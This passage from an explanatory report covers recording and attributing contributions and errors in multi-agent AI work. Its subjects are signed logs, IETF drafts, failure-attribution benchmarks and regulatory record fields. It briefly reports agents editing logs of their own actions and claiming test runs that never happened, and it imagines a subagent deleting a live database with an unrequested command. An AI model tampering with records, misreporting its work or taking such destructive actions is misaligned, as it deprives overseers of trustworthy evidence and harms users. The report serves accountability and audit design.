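Now suppose that the part of the harness that starts the test runner holds the key and signs the command, the output and the time. The agent can still write anything in its report, but a reviewer can compare the report's 4.2% with a signed count that the agent could not alter. If the agent claims a test run that never happened, there will be no signed entry for it.

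The July incident gives some support for this separation. Agents often edited logs of their own actions when they could reach them, but a different mechanism produced the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues read, so the edits didn't affect those transcripts. Mismatched entries in some transcripts show that separate logging can still fail, so the signing component also has to be out of the agent's reach.

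This is hard on Mara's machine because her agents run commands under her account, so they can usually read any file that she can, including one that holds a key. Birkholz and colleagues mention protections that range from keeping the key in a separate process to dedicated hardware that resists physical tampering. Git has the same weakness, since it can sign commits without identifying who requested the signature. If Mara's key is unlocked when an agent makes a commit, the commit gets her valid signature, even though she may never have seen the work. A hardware key that she must touch for each signature would prevent most of this, and would suit E9, where the record needs to show that she personally approved something.

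The text of E3 came from a model on a provider's servers. Mara's harness can sign what it received, including the model identifier in the response, but only the provider could sign a statement that this model produced this text.

Even the right key holder can vouch only for what passed through it. If the tool that displayed the log had cut "30 March" short, the harness would correctly sign "3 March" as the tool's output. The signed output would still show the reviewer what the subagent had been given to read.

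### A draft format for signed conversation records

The proposal by Birkholz and colleagues is another Internet-Draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's standards. It defines a common format that a program could translate different vendors' agent logs into. A record identifies the session, the model and its provider, and lists entries in order. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of the model's reasoning or a system event. A program signs the whole record at the end of the conversation or at set checkpoints. Changes made before signing go unnoticed, so the format protects long sessions less well than short ones unless checkpoints are frequent.

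The most useful idea for attribution is a field called `recording-agent`, although it is optional. It holds the name and, optionally, the version of the tool that made the record, separately from the agent that held the conversation, so readers can judge the two differently. If the Copilot trailers had included such a field, people could have identified the ones written by the faulty versions of VS Code.

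The draft is weaker at recording who said what. A message has the type `user` or `assistant`, and `user` covers input from a human "or upstream agent". The orchestrating agent's instructions to the first subagent would therefore get the same type as Mara's request in E1. The draft's `contributor` field doesn't distinguish them, because it applies to line ranges in files. It also has the same four types as Agent Trace and no place for a person's name. Birkholz and colleagues nevertheless offer it as a way to meet rules on identifying people, including one in the EU's AI Act about the natural persons who verify certain results. As with Agent Trace, names could go only in fields that each vendor invents.

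Timestamps on individual entries are optional too, so a valid record could have the same gap that the July investigators had to fill with estimates. The file also has a summary with the session's identifier, the agent's vendor and the start time in an "unprotected" header, so that readers can inspect it without opening the record. Anyone could change that summary without breaking the signature. A careful reader would take these details from the signed part, where the start time is also optional.

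Version 00 of the draft dates from February 2026 and expired on 29 August, since Internet-Drafts last at most six months. It was intended to become a standard, but like any Internet-Draft it has no official standing. According to the draft, the part on attributing lines in files has not yet been tested on real session data.

IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists three Internet-Drafts that cite the draft by Birkholz and colleagues, including one on auditing how agents delegate work. Another, *vCon Agent Session* (McCarthy-Howe, 2026), would put these records inside vCon, a format for storing conversations that already has ways to identify the parties. Slides from an IETF meeting describe this as putting every actor, human or agent, "in one party model". Using vCon might supply the missing names. But the vCon draft lists the Birkholz draft as a normative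 reference, which implementers have to follow, and the first version of the Birkholz draft has lapsed.

### What an independent service adds

Dealing with a stolen key, a disputed signing time or a quietly deleted record requires evidence kept outside Mara's machine. Birkholz and colleagues suggest timestamping services and transparency logs. A transparency log is a public or shared list that only allows additions. Mara's harness would send each signed record to the service, which would add it to the list and return a receipt with the time. To keep her prompts private, the harness could send only a hash of the record, which is enough to prove later that the record existed.

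The receipt shows that a record existed by a certain time, not when the events in it took place. If the harness submitted E3 at 17:00 with a timestamp of 14:00, the receipt would show only that E3 existed by 17:00. The service also cannot detect entries that nobody sent, or check whether the harness wrote the truth.

Most teams already have a modest version of this. When Mara pushes her commit to a shared server, the server can log which account sent it and when. That log is better evidence of time than the dates inside the commit, which come from her own machine, where she or an agent can set them to anything. But the log only shows which account was used, not who was using it.

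How much more a team needs depends on whether anyone has a reason to dispute the record. Mara's colleagues probably don't. Wijk and colleagues had more reason to be careful, because they were investigating OpenAI's agents and got the transcripts and the copy of the board from OpenAI. They had no direct access to its infrastructure. OpenAI told them that the transcripts were unredacted, and they noticed no sign of redaction. If an outside service had issued receipts as the agents ran, the investigators could have checked whether those records had changed since.

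## Whether knowing the producer shows who caused the error

Suppose Mara's team has given each of the nine entries a correct, signed label. A colleague who finds the wrong date can see that the first subagent wrote E3, the orchestrating agent wrote E5 and Mara approved E9, but still has to decide who caused the mistake. The subagent misread the log, but the orchestrating agent could have opened the log before copying the date, and Mara could have opened it before approving E9.

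Researchers call this problem failure attribution. They collect runs in which a group of agents failed a task, have experts decide which agent and which step were responsible, and measure how often an automatic method agrees with them. Every step in these logs is labeled with the agent that produced it, so the scores roughly show how often a method can find the cause of an error when it knows who produced each step.

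### The decisive error

The usual definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* A run is a transcript of steps, with one agent acting at each step, and it either succeeds or fails. To test a step, imagine correcting what the agent did there and letting the rest of the run unfold from that point. If the run would then have succeeded, the step passes the test. Several steps may pass, and the decisive error is the earliest of them. In a simplified form of the notation that Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, use for the same definition:

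```
Z(run) = 1 if the run failed, 0 if it succeeded
step i passes if Z(run with step i corrected) = 0
decisive error = the earliest step that passes
faulty agent   = the agent that acted at that step
```

Researchers report two scores. Agent-level accuracy is the share of failed runs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step-level accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. Suppose a subagent acts at steps 4, 7 and 9 and the decisive error is at step 7. A method that outputs "the subagent, at step 9" gets the agent right and the step wrong. If a method picks a step and then looks up which agent took it, it can't get the step right and the agent wrong, because each step has only one agent.

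### Several corrections would have saved the report

Suppose the failure in Mara's record is that the committed report has the wrong date. If the subagent had written 30 March in E3, the orchestrating agent would have copied the right date. The date would also have been right if the orchestrating agent had checked the log while drafting E5, or if Mara had sent the report back at E9. All three entries pass the test, and E3 is the decisive error only because the decisive error is defined as the earliest entry that passes.

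That convention is reasonable because repairing the earliest error also protects any work that depends on it, such as code the second subagent may have written based on the date. But it is still a convention, and applying a rule based on the last chance to prevent the failure would give E9 on the same facts.

The earliest-step rule also needs a decision about what counts as an error. If the orchestrating agent's instructions in E2 had told the subagent to quote the log line, the wrong date would probably not have survived, and E2 comes before E3. Mara could have asked for checked dates even earlier, in E1. Unless someone judges that E1 and E2 were acceptable, though less careful than they could have been, the search will go back to the first entry every time. Similarly, Tom could have fixed the date in E8, but he was rounding a percentage, and there was nothing wrong with how he did that.

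*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest one at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake is not yet decisive while a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. In the paper's example, an agent invents a fact, a verifier fails to notice two steps later, and the blame goes to the verifier. Under this rule, the decisive step in Mara's record is E9 if her approval included checking dates, and E3 if she was only giving permission to merge and nobody else had the job of checking.

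Their formal definition is stricter than their explanation of it. Under the definition, failure is inevitable only when every feasible continuation of the run fails. Mara could have opened the log whatever her job was, so a literal reading gives E9 in both cases.

Sometimes the missing check is the problem. If Mara's team worked under MHRA's rule on manual transcriptions, a reviewer might well conclude that the fault was the missing verification. The record has no entry for that verification, so nobody could have labelled it, and a method that chooses among the steps in a transcript could only assign the fault to a step that took place.

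### The first benchmark, and where scores stood in 2026

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 logs of failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. CaptainAgent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, supplied 126 of the logs, most of them short. The other 58 are 5 to 130 steps long and come from Magentic-One, which uses a fixed team designed by hand. The tasks are mostly questions that require searching the web and combining what the agents find. Over several rounds, experts decided which agent was responsible for each failure, at which step, and why.

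The study tested three ways of using a language model to find the error:

- All-at-Once gives the model the whole log and asks for the agent and step.
- Step-by-Step shows the log one step at a time and asks at each whether the error has happened yet.
- Binary Search asks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats the question on that half.

In the original results, All-at-Once found the right agent about half the time (51.1% to 54.3%) and the right step about one time in eight (12.5% to 13.5%), according to Chen and colleagues, who used the same model. Liao and colleagues have since compared these methods with newer ones on all 184 logs, mostly with GPT-4o and without giving the model the correct answer to the task:

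| Method | CaptainAgent logs: agent | CaptainAgent logs: step | Magentic-One logs: agent | Magentic-One logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| All-at-Once | 59.5% | 15.9% | 48.3% | 5.2% |
| Step-by-Step | 28.3% | 17.8% | 34.3% | 6.9% |
| Binary Search | 30.1% | 16.6% | 36.2% | 6.9% |
| CHIEF (2026) | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA (2026), their own method | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

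The rows are not strictly comparable. Where a rival method had no complete public code, Liao and colleagues reported its published score if that was higher than the score from their own rerun. This favours the rivals, so it doesn't explain EMFA's lead, but the lead is small. On the Magentic-One logs, EMFA's 32.8% is 19 of 58 logs, two more than CHIEF's total.

All three of the 2025 methods did worse than random guessing at finding the step that caused the error in the CaptainAgent logs. The newer methods have roughly tripled step accuracy on those logs and more than tripled it on the Magentic-One logs, where they still miss about two steps in three.

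Newer language models have also improved at the task without any special method. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, prompted five recent commercial models and seven small open ones:

| Model | CaptainAgent logs: agent | CaptainAgent logs: step | Magentic-One logs: agent | Magentic-One logs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
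| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Best small model in each column | 41.3% | 22.2% | 60.7% | 10.7% |

These percentages are all consistent with test sets of 63 and 28 logs, about half of Who&When, so the scores in this table can't be ranked against those in the previous one. On 28 logs, the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in finding the step is one log. Zheng and colleagues describe the commercial models as only modestly better than the small ones on the Magentic-One logs, but the difference looks larger in their own figures, where the commercial models found the step in 7 to 11 of the 28 logs and the small ones in 0 to 3.

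### Why the step is harder to find, especially in long logs

Agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy partly because a log usually has fewer agents than steps. If five agents produce a log of 100 steps, a random guess has a one in five chance of naming the right agent and a one in 100 chance of naming the right step. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that step accuracy in the 2025 results averaged about 15% on logs of around ten steps and fell to nearly zero on those close to 100.

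Liao and colleagues divided the Magentic-One logs into six groups by length, from 5–16 steps to 113–130. EMFA's step accuracy held up relatively well as the logs grew, but its agent accuracy fell on some of the longer ones. Each group has only 9 to 11 logs, so one log can change a score by about ten percentage points, and the shape of the trend is uncertain.

The position of the error matters as well as the length of the log. Chen and colleagues divided the decisive steps in their own Magentic-One logs into three equal groups by when they occurred. Their method found 8% of the early errors, 19% of the middle ones and 52% of the late ones. A bad plan at the start may do no visible damage until much later, whereas a late error often contradicts something nearby. Accuracy stayed fairly level across positions in the other two systems they studied. E3 resembles Magentic-One's early errors because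 it is a plausible sentence that causes no crash and that no later entry contradicts.

The experts also disagree with each other. Before they discussed the cases, Chen and colleagues' annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. An automatic method that misses the official step may therefore have chosen the same step as one of the experts did at first. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that keeps the different views instead of treating disagreement as noise. This seems sensible for a case like Mara's, where E3 and E9 are both defensible.

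### What agents had in front of them

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it was given to read. Chen and colleagues reviewed its 184 logs and judged that in at least 21% of them, developers couldn't reliably find the cause from the outputs alone.

They therefore built a benchmark, TraceElephant, that also records the inputs. It has 220 failed runs from Captain-Agent, Magentic-One and SWE-Agent, a coding agent. For every step it stores the agent's name, its full input, its output and any tool logs. It also stores metadata about the whole run, such as the prompts, the tools available and the system's design. An AI agent then searched these records for the decisive step, with the correct answer to the task available to it:

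| What the searching agent could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| Everything, and it could rerun steps | 67% | 33% |

Inputs and metadata each help a little on their own, but together they raise step accuracy from 17% to 30%, the 76% relative improvement that Chen and colleagues report. They raise the agent score by only 22%, because a reader can often work out which agent was at fault from the roles and outputs.

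E3 shows why inputs matter. Its label would be the same whether the subagent misread the log, received a shortened date or copied one from its instructions. A reader could tell which happened in a minute or two by checking the subagent's prompt and the log text it received.

Being able to rerun steps raised the result only from 30.3% to 33.3%, or six more runs out of 220, which is less than one might expect. But the searching agent mostly replayed single steps to check a guess it had already made, so this is a weak test of how much reruns could help.

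### Following an error through the run

The newer methods get much of their advantage from tracing how an error spread. EMFA, Liao and colleagues' method, starts at the step where the wrong result becomes visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied its information, as a reviewer would with a provenance graph. A language model then goes through those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where another agent passed it on or changed it, and where somebody corrected it. EMFA also looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.

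EMFA keeps at most two suspected steps from each of these searches. A language model then judges whether a small repair at each suspected step would have made the run succeed. If more than one repair would have worked, EMFA applies fixed principles to distinguish the step that introduced the error from steps that passed it on or exposed it.

On Mara's record, EMFA would probably mark E3 as the source, E5 as a carrier and E9 as the place where the failure showed. Repairing any of the three would rescue the report, so the choice of E3 would depend on the fixed principles. This is reasonable, but a team that held its reviewers responsible for dates would need different principles.

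Tracing the spread clearly contributes to the scores. When Liao and colleagues removed that part and kept only the search for loops, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 13.5% on the CaptainAgent logs and from 32.8% to 1.7% on the Magentic-One logs. Oddly, EMFA scored higher with GPT-4o, an old model, than with any of the three newer open models they tried, possibly because they developed its prompts on GPT-4o.

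However, EMFA never runs the corrected step, and relies instead on a model's opinion of what would have happened. Liao and colleagues chose this to match Who&When, whose experts also relied on judgement. A high score therefore shows that EMFA's results match the experts' judgements about what a correction would have done, which were not tested by running the corrected step either.

### Models hold more information than they report

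Zheng and colleagues wanted to know whether language models fail at this task because they can't recognise the faulty step or because they recognise it but don't report it. They recorded the numbers that the seven small open models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, computed while reading a transcript. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to pick out the faulty step from those numbers.

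The probes did much better than the models' answers. For a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, the best of three prompting methods found the step in 14.3% of the CaptainAgent test logs, while the probe found it in 47.6%. On the Magentic-One logs, the figures were 7.1% and 28.6%. So a small model's internal state can hold nearly as much information about the error as a large commercial model's answer.

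They also found attention heads (the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on) that concentrate on the faulty step, and separate heads that most influence the answer. Adding the first group's choice to the second group's signal, which they call grafting, raised the Qwen model's step accuracy to 30.2% and 10.7%.

The probes had an advantage, though, because they learned from labelled logs in the same benchmark, and the prompted models did not. Some of their success could come from learning where in a log the annotators usually place the error. The result still suggests that a model's internals may contain information about the error that its answer to "which step went wrong?" leaves out. But Mara couldn't use probes on a commercial model, because only the provider has access to the internals.

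### When more than one agent is at fault

Zhang and colleagues' definition of a decisive error assumes that correcting one entry is enough to make the work succeed. Suppose the colleague counts the work as failed if either the date in the report or the alert threshold on line 12 is wrong, and that Tom's new threshold is too high. Correcting only E3 leaves the threshold wrong, and correcting only E8 leaves the date wrong. The work fails in both cases, so it has no decisive error under this definition.

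Wang and colleagues extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction "yields the largest reduction in the system failure". This requires a way to measure how serious each failure is. A team that depends on its alerts would choose E8, while one about to send the report to a customer might choose E3.

*ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) instead defines the answer for a failed run as a set of faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. For Mara's record, the set could contain the first subagent (E3, a misreading) and Tom (E8, a wrong setting), and nobody would need to rank them.

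Aegis-Bench is a collection of more than 9,000 runs in which several agents may be at fault. On this benchmark, ASCon, a small trained model, had F1 scores (out of 100) of 86.5 for naming the faulty agents, 38.3 for naming the types of failure and 31.8 for matching each agent to its type of failure. The strongest alternative, a language model trained for the task, scored 86.6 for naming the agents but only 17.9 for the matching.

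To locate steps, Jiang and colleagues went back to choosing one agent and one step per run. ASCon found the right step in 63.3% of runs from the collection it had trained on, but in only 20.1% of the Who&When logs, which were new to it. On those logs it was more useful as an aid to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, whose step accuracy rose from 22.3% to 43.5% when it was given ASCon's predictions.

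### Rerunning the step

*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) states the strict position in its title. An executed counterfactual is a correction that somebody has made and run. For example, Mara's team could replace "3 March" with "30 March" in E3, rerun the orchestrating agent from that point and check whether the report comes out right.

Because the model's answers vary, the team would have to rerun a step many times. Suppose (the numbers are invented) the team repeats the first subagent's work 20 times with the original prompt and log. If the subagent writes 3 March in 18 runs, something in the instructions, the display or the model makes this mistake likely, and similar entries are suspect. If it writes 3 March in only one run, the original error was probably a rare slip. One correct run with a clearer instruction would then not show that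 the new instruction helped, because the old one also gave the right date in 19 of 20 runs.

To do this, the team needs the prompt, the log file as it was at the time, the tool versions and a model version that the provider still offers, in addition to the contributors' names. If the agents changed anything outside the project, such as a database, the team also has to restore it or work on a copy.

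Nobody can rerun E9, because Mara now knows that the date was wrong and would look for it. The team can only estimate whether she would have noticed it with another ten minutes, or with a note saying that nobody had checked the dates.

### Causing an error and answering for it

Identifying what caused an error doesn't settle who has to deal with the consequences. Under a sign-off rule like the Linux kernel's, Mara answers for the date even though a subagent got it wrong. Finding that E3 was the decisive error helps her correct the report and find related mistakes, but it doesn't transfer responsibility to a subagent whose session has ended.

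Chen and colleagues' rule brings the two questions closer together, because it assigns the failure to an agent that had a duty to catch the mistake and didn't. This makes sense for developers who want to know which part of a system to improve. But the result depends on who was given which job, and a record of who produced what doesn't include that. The team has to decide it separately, preferably before anything goes wrong, because afterwards people may have reasons to remember the arrangement differently.

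| Question about the wrong date | What can answer it |
|---|---|
| Who first wrote it? | The labels, and the links from the report back to E3 |
| Had the subagent received a wrong or shortened date? | The stored input to E3 |
| Would a clearer instruction have prevented it? | Repeated reruns with each instruction |
| Should the orchestrating agent or Mara have caught it? | A decision about who checks what |
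| Who has to correct the report? | The sign-off |

The difference matters more when an agent does damage. Suppose the second subagent had deleted a live database while testing its fix, and could do so only because Mara's account had far more access than the task needed. The command would be correctly labelled as the subagent's. The company that makes the agent could say that the access settings caused the loss, and Mara's employer could say that the agent ran a command nobody had asked for. Both would be right in the sense that either narrower access or a different command would have saved the database. The earliest-step rule might favour the company, because somebody set up the access before the agent ran the command, perhaps years earlier and in a system that doesn't record who did it.

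## Which fields each entry needs, tested on the example record

A team can rerun a step, trace a date back to a log or find out who gave an agent too much access only if someone recorded the necessary details at the time, so it must choose its fields before it knows what will go wrong. Financial regulators have already chosen fields for trades, where either a person or a program may have made the decision, and others are now trying to do the same for AI agents.

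### Trading rules that name a person or an algorithm

The EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (MiFIR) requires investment firms to report trades to supervisors, who use the reports to look for market abuse. The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), which lists 65 fields for each report. Two of them concern who was behind the trade:

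- Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm that decided to buy or sell.
- Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that determined how to carry this out, for example by choosing the exchange.

The answers can differ, as when a fund manager decides to buy and a program picks the exchange. This is close to the difference between instructing an entry and producing it. Mara decided that the service needed a fix (E1), and the second subagent wrote it (E6). But an algorithm can appear in both fields, so a report may name no human decision-maker at the firm. Two more fields give the country of the branch that supervises the person, and don't apply to algorithms.

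Firms identify people by a national identifier and algorithms by a code of up to 50 characters. The algorithm's identifier must be unique to each set of code or trading strategy, and the firm can never reuse it. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is the configuration identifier suggested earlier, together with the version of the model that responded.

When a person and an algorithm both help carry out a trade, the firm names whichever is "primarily responsible", using criteria it set in advance. The EU's rules for crypto-asset firms, in the Official Journal of the European Union's *RTS on record keeping* (2025), have a similar field for investment decisions. They also mention a person and an algorithm deciding together, which the 2017 article on decisions does not. One name is enough for a supervisor who wants to know whom to question first, but on line 12 of Mara's code it would leave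 out either Tom or the subagent.

MiFIR handles chains between companies better than most agent systems do. A firm that passes an order to another can leave the reporting to the receiver only if it also passes on details such as an identifier for the person or algorithm responsible for the decision. The receiver then copies that identifier into its own report. A sender that leaves out these details has to report the trade itself, so it has a reason to include them.

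Regulators sometimes collect fields they don't need. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, lists optional MiFIR fields that national supervisors should stop prioritising because they don't use them or can get the information elsewhere. Fields 57 and 59 aren't on the list, but this is weak evidence that they are useful, since the list covers only optional fields. ESMA also proposes to relax the matching of the index name field in its derivatives reports, because free text is hard to match between two parties. Contributor names have the same problem. "The log agent", "small model" and `subagent-1` could all mean the same contributor, so a record should take its identifiers from a fixed list.

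### Health records, the AI Act and agent logs

The Provenance resource in FHIR, a health data standard from HL7, has an "on behalf of" field. It serves much the same purpose as the PROV relation described earlier, and MiFIR's two fields have no equivalent.

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. It mentions people only once, in a requirement to log the "identification of the natural persons involved in the verification of results", as quoted by Birkholz and colleagues. That requirement covers only biometric identification systems, which must also log when each use began and ended, the reference database and the input that led to a match. These fields record who verified a result but not who requested it.

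*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format for AI agents that is meant to satisfy Article 12. The draft leaves the limit to biometric systems out of its checklist and gives August 2026 as the date the logging duty takes effect. But an amending law that entered into force on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

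Each record in Sharif's format has twelve required fields, including an identifier, a time, the agent's identity and version, the session, the action and its outcome. The model field is optional. The required field `parent_record_id` points to the previous record in the session, not to the instruction that led to the entry. A separate delegation record identifies the agent that received a task and contains a hash of the instructions.

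People appear in the record only when they override an agent or the agent escalates a decision to them, and then preferably under a pseudonym. Sharif's worked example, in which a bot transfers £500, identifies the bot, the model that approved the payment and the gateway that wrote the log, but not anyone who wanted the money sent.

The format also requires the log to store hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the raw data. Mara's team could use a hash to confirm that a saved copy of the text the first subagent read was genuine, but if they had deleted the text, they couldn't tell from the hash whether it said 3 March or 30 March.

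Sharif's most useful addition is that high-risk systems must log the authorisation decision before running any action that changes something outside the agent. For the deleted database in the previous section, this record could identify the rule that allowed the command, which neither the command nor its label would show.

| List | Who produced it | Who instructed it | Who accepted it | Who answers for it |
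|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiFIR reports | A person or an algorithm | A person or an algorithm | No field | The firm |
| AI Act, Article 12 | No field | No field | People who verified a biometric result | No field |
| Agent Audit Trail | The agent and its version | The delegating agent | A person, after an override or escalation | No field |

The agent format has no official standing. The current version, dated 19 August, expires on 19 February 2027. The IETF listed the first version of Sharif's draft as an individual submission. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), updated in September, is also an individual submission.

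### Three entries written out

The table below gives E3, E6 and E8 all the fields the three views would require. As before, the details are invented. The work takes place on 2 April 2026, and the times are in UTC.

| Field | E3, the claim about the log | E6, the 20 lines of code | E8, Tom's changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | `E3` | `E6` | `E8` |
| Time and clock source | 10:04:12, Mara's laptop | 10:31:40, Mara's laptop | 11:15:03, Mara's laptop |
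| Kind of contributor | AI agent | AI agent | Person |
| Contributor identity | `subagent-1` | `subagent-2` | `tom@example.org` |
| Responding model and version | `small-model-2026-01-15` | `small-model-2026-01-15` | None |
| Prompt and configuration | `prompt_1`, `config-a` | `prompt_2`, `config-a` | None |
| Parent entry | `E2` | `E2` | None |
| Inputs used | `log-1`, the log text as the tool displayed it | `src/alerts.py` before the change | `E7` (code), `E5` (report) |
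| Instructing person | Mara, in `E1` | Mara, in `E1` | Tom, on his own initiative |
| Accepting person | Mara, in `E9`, through the report | Mara, in `E9` | Mara, in `E9` |
| Label written by | Harness | Harness | Tom, by hand |

"Parent entry" here means the entry whose instruction led to this one. An earlier version of the same text or code counts as an input.

A colleague can use `log-1` and `prompt_1` to check whether the subagent misread the log. E6 doesn't list E3 as an input, which suggests that the code doesn't rely on the wrong date. The colleague should still read `prompt_2`, because the orchestrating agent could have put the date there.

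The orchestrating agent accepted the date before Mara did, but it doesn't appear in E3's accepting field, which is for people. A reader can see what the agent did from E5, which would list E3 as an input.

Filling in the table also shows that E8 should be two entries, because Tom changed a threshold and rounded a percentage in different files and probably for different reasons. None of the eleven fields is meant for reasons, but Tom's prompt field is empty, so he could put them there. He might write "too many false alarms" for the threshold and "easier to read" for the percentage.

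The harness could fill in almost everything for E3 and E6 on its own. E8 depends on Tom identifying himself, because otherwise he would appear as Mara.

### Removing one field at a time

ESMA judged fields by whether supervisors used them. A small team can run a similar test by deleting each field in turn and checking which of the four questions from the first section it can no longer answer.

| Field removed | What a reader can no longer tell | Entries affected |
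|---|---|---|
| Entry identifier | Who produced the date in the report, because E5 has nothing to point to | E3 |
| Time and clock source | None of the four, but not when the entry was made | All three |
| Kind of contributor | Nothing, if the identity makes it clear | None |
| Contributor identity | Who produced the changes, since "person" would suggest Mara | E8 |
| Responding model and version | None of the four, but a recall would miss these entries | E3, E6 |
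| Prompt and configuration | Who produced the wrong date, if it may have been in the instructions | E3 |
| Parent entry | Which agent instructed the subagent | E3, E6 |
| Inputs used | Who produced the threshold that Tom replaced | E8 |
| Instructing person | Whether anybody asked for the changes | E8 |
| Accepting person | Who accepted the entry, and who answers for it | All three |
| Label written by | None of the four, but not how far to trust the answers | All three |

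Every question can still be answered without four of the fields, but three of those are worth keeping. Without times, a reader couldn't tell whether the test tool counted its 42 failures before or after the second subagent wrote its fix, and so whether the report's "4%" describes the old code or the new. The model's version helps a reader find the affected entries if that version is recalled. Recording who or what wrote each label helps when a program turns out to have labelled entries wrongly, as VS Code did.

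MiFIR also guards against wrong labels by requiring firms to regularly compare their trading records with samples that supervisors send back. Mara's team could do a small version of this by checking 20 labels a month against the session logs.

The kind of contributor is the easiest field to drop. MiFIR does without it, because people and algorithms have identifiers in different formats.

Deleting one field at a time makes fields that back each other up look unnecessary. The instructing person in E3 seems redundant because a reader can follow the parent entry to E2 and from there to Mara's request in E1. But if the team had deleted the orchestrating agent's session log, Mara's name in E3 would be the only remaining link to her. The parent entry has a backup too, because `prompt_1` may carry its own label with the orchestrating agent's name. If the team removed the parent entry, the instructing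 person and the label on the prompt, a reader could not trace E3 to the orchestrating agent or to Mara.

The test also shows that no field in the list directly records who is accountable for an entry. Mara is accountable for all three only because her team has a rule that whoever approves work is accountable for it. The team could write that rule down once for the whole project.

### Sorting the fields

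Most of these values are the same for long stretches of a session, and some matter only for certain entries.

| Where to record it | Fields |
|---|---|
| On every entry | Identifier, time, contributor identity |
| On every entry that a model wrote | Responding model and version |
| On claims that someone may rely on | Inputs used, and whether anyone checked the claim against them |
| On changes to a file | The earlier version, and the reason if a person made the change |
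| Once per session | Clock source, configuration, opening prompt, parent entry, instructing person, kind of each contributor, writer of the labels |
| Once per approval | Accepting person, and what the approval covers |

Birkholz and colleagues divide the fields in a similar way. Their session-level data includes the agent's main model and, optionally, the harness version and the Git commit the agent started from. Each entry has optional fields for its own identifier, parent, time and model. Sharif puts the clock source, a hash of the configuration and the list of tools in the session's first record, but repeats the agent's identity and version in every record after that.

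Storing the parent and the instructing person only once works for subagents, because each one starts with a single prompt from a single source. But Mara may give the orchestrating agent a new instruction every few minutes in her own session, so each entry there needs a link to the instruction it followed. Each entry also has to keep its contributor's identity, because one session contains messages from people, agents and tools.

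Each entry keeps its own model field because a fallback can change the model partway through the record. Saving the model once and noting exceptions would take less space, but a missing note could then mean either that there was no fallback or that the harness failed to log one.

Tom's changes don't belong to a session, so E8 needs all of its fields on the entry itself. Work done by hand therefore takes the most effort to label, although it is usually a small part of the record.

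### Storage for 1,000 entries

The size estimates below assume that a session has 1,000 entries and that a model wrote 500 of them. People might rely on 100 of the entries, so those also list their inputs. The harness stores the labels as JSON, a common text format, with 36-character identifiers and 64-character hashes. The sizes are rounded and include the field names.

| Field | Bytes per entry | Total if every entry has it | Total if stored only where needed |
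|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 50 | 50 kB | 50 kB |
| Time | 40 | 40 kB | 40 kB |
| Contributor identity | 50, or 20 as a short code | 50 kB | 20 kB |
| Responding model and version | 50 | 50 kB | 25 kB |
| Inputs used | 100 | 100 kB | 10 kB |
| Prompt and configuration | 160 | 160 kB | Once |
| Clock source, kind, parent entry, both people, writer of the label | 220 | 220 kB | Once |
| Session header | | | 1 kB |
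| **Total** | | **670 kB** | **146 kB** |

The full version averages 670 bytes per entry. This is plausible, since Sharif estimates 500 to 800 bytes for a record with only the required fields and 800 to 2,000 for one with optional fields. Storing values only where they are needed cuts the total by nearly 80%. Sharif expects compression to shrink such logs to 10–20% of their size, which would reduce the smaller version to 15–29 kB.

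The text of the entries takes up much more space than the labels. At an average of 2,000 characters per entry, the text takes 2 MB, and the smaller set of labels adds about 7%. A team that runs 20 such sessions a day for 250 days a year would store about 11 GB annually before compression, which costs very little.

Saving each model call's full input separately would waste a lot of storage, because a model usually receives the whole session so far with every call. If the 500 calls are spread evenly through the session, the average input is 1 MB, and saving all of them takes 500 MB, 250 times as much as the text itself. The real figure would be lower because harnesses shorten long sessions. Since an input consists mostly of earlier entries, the harness can instead save the text once and keep a list of entry identifiers for each call. It also has to record when it shortened or summarised anything,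 because otherwise the list would include material that the model never received.

Signing takes time as well as space. Sharif puts hashing and signing at about 2 milliseconds per record, or 2 seconds for the session's 1,000 records. Getting a timestamp from an outside service takes 50 to 200 milliseconds per record, or 50 to 200 seconds for the session if timestamps are requested one at a time, so Sharif recommends sending the records in batches.

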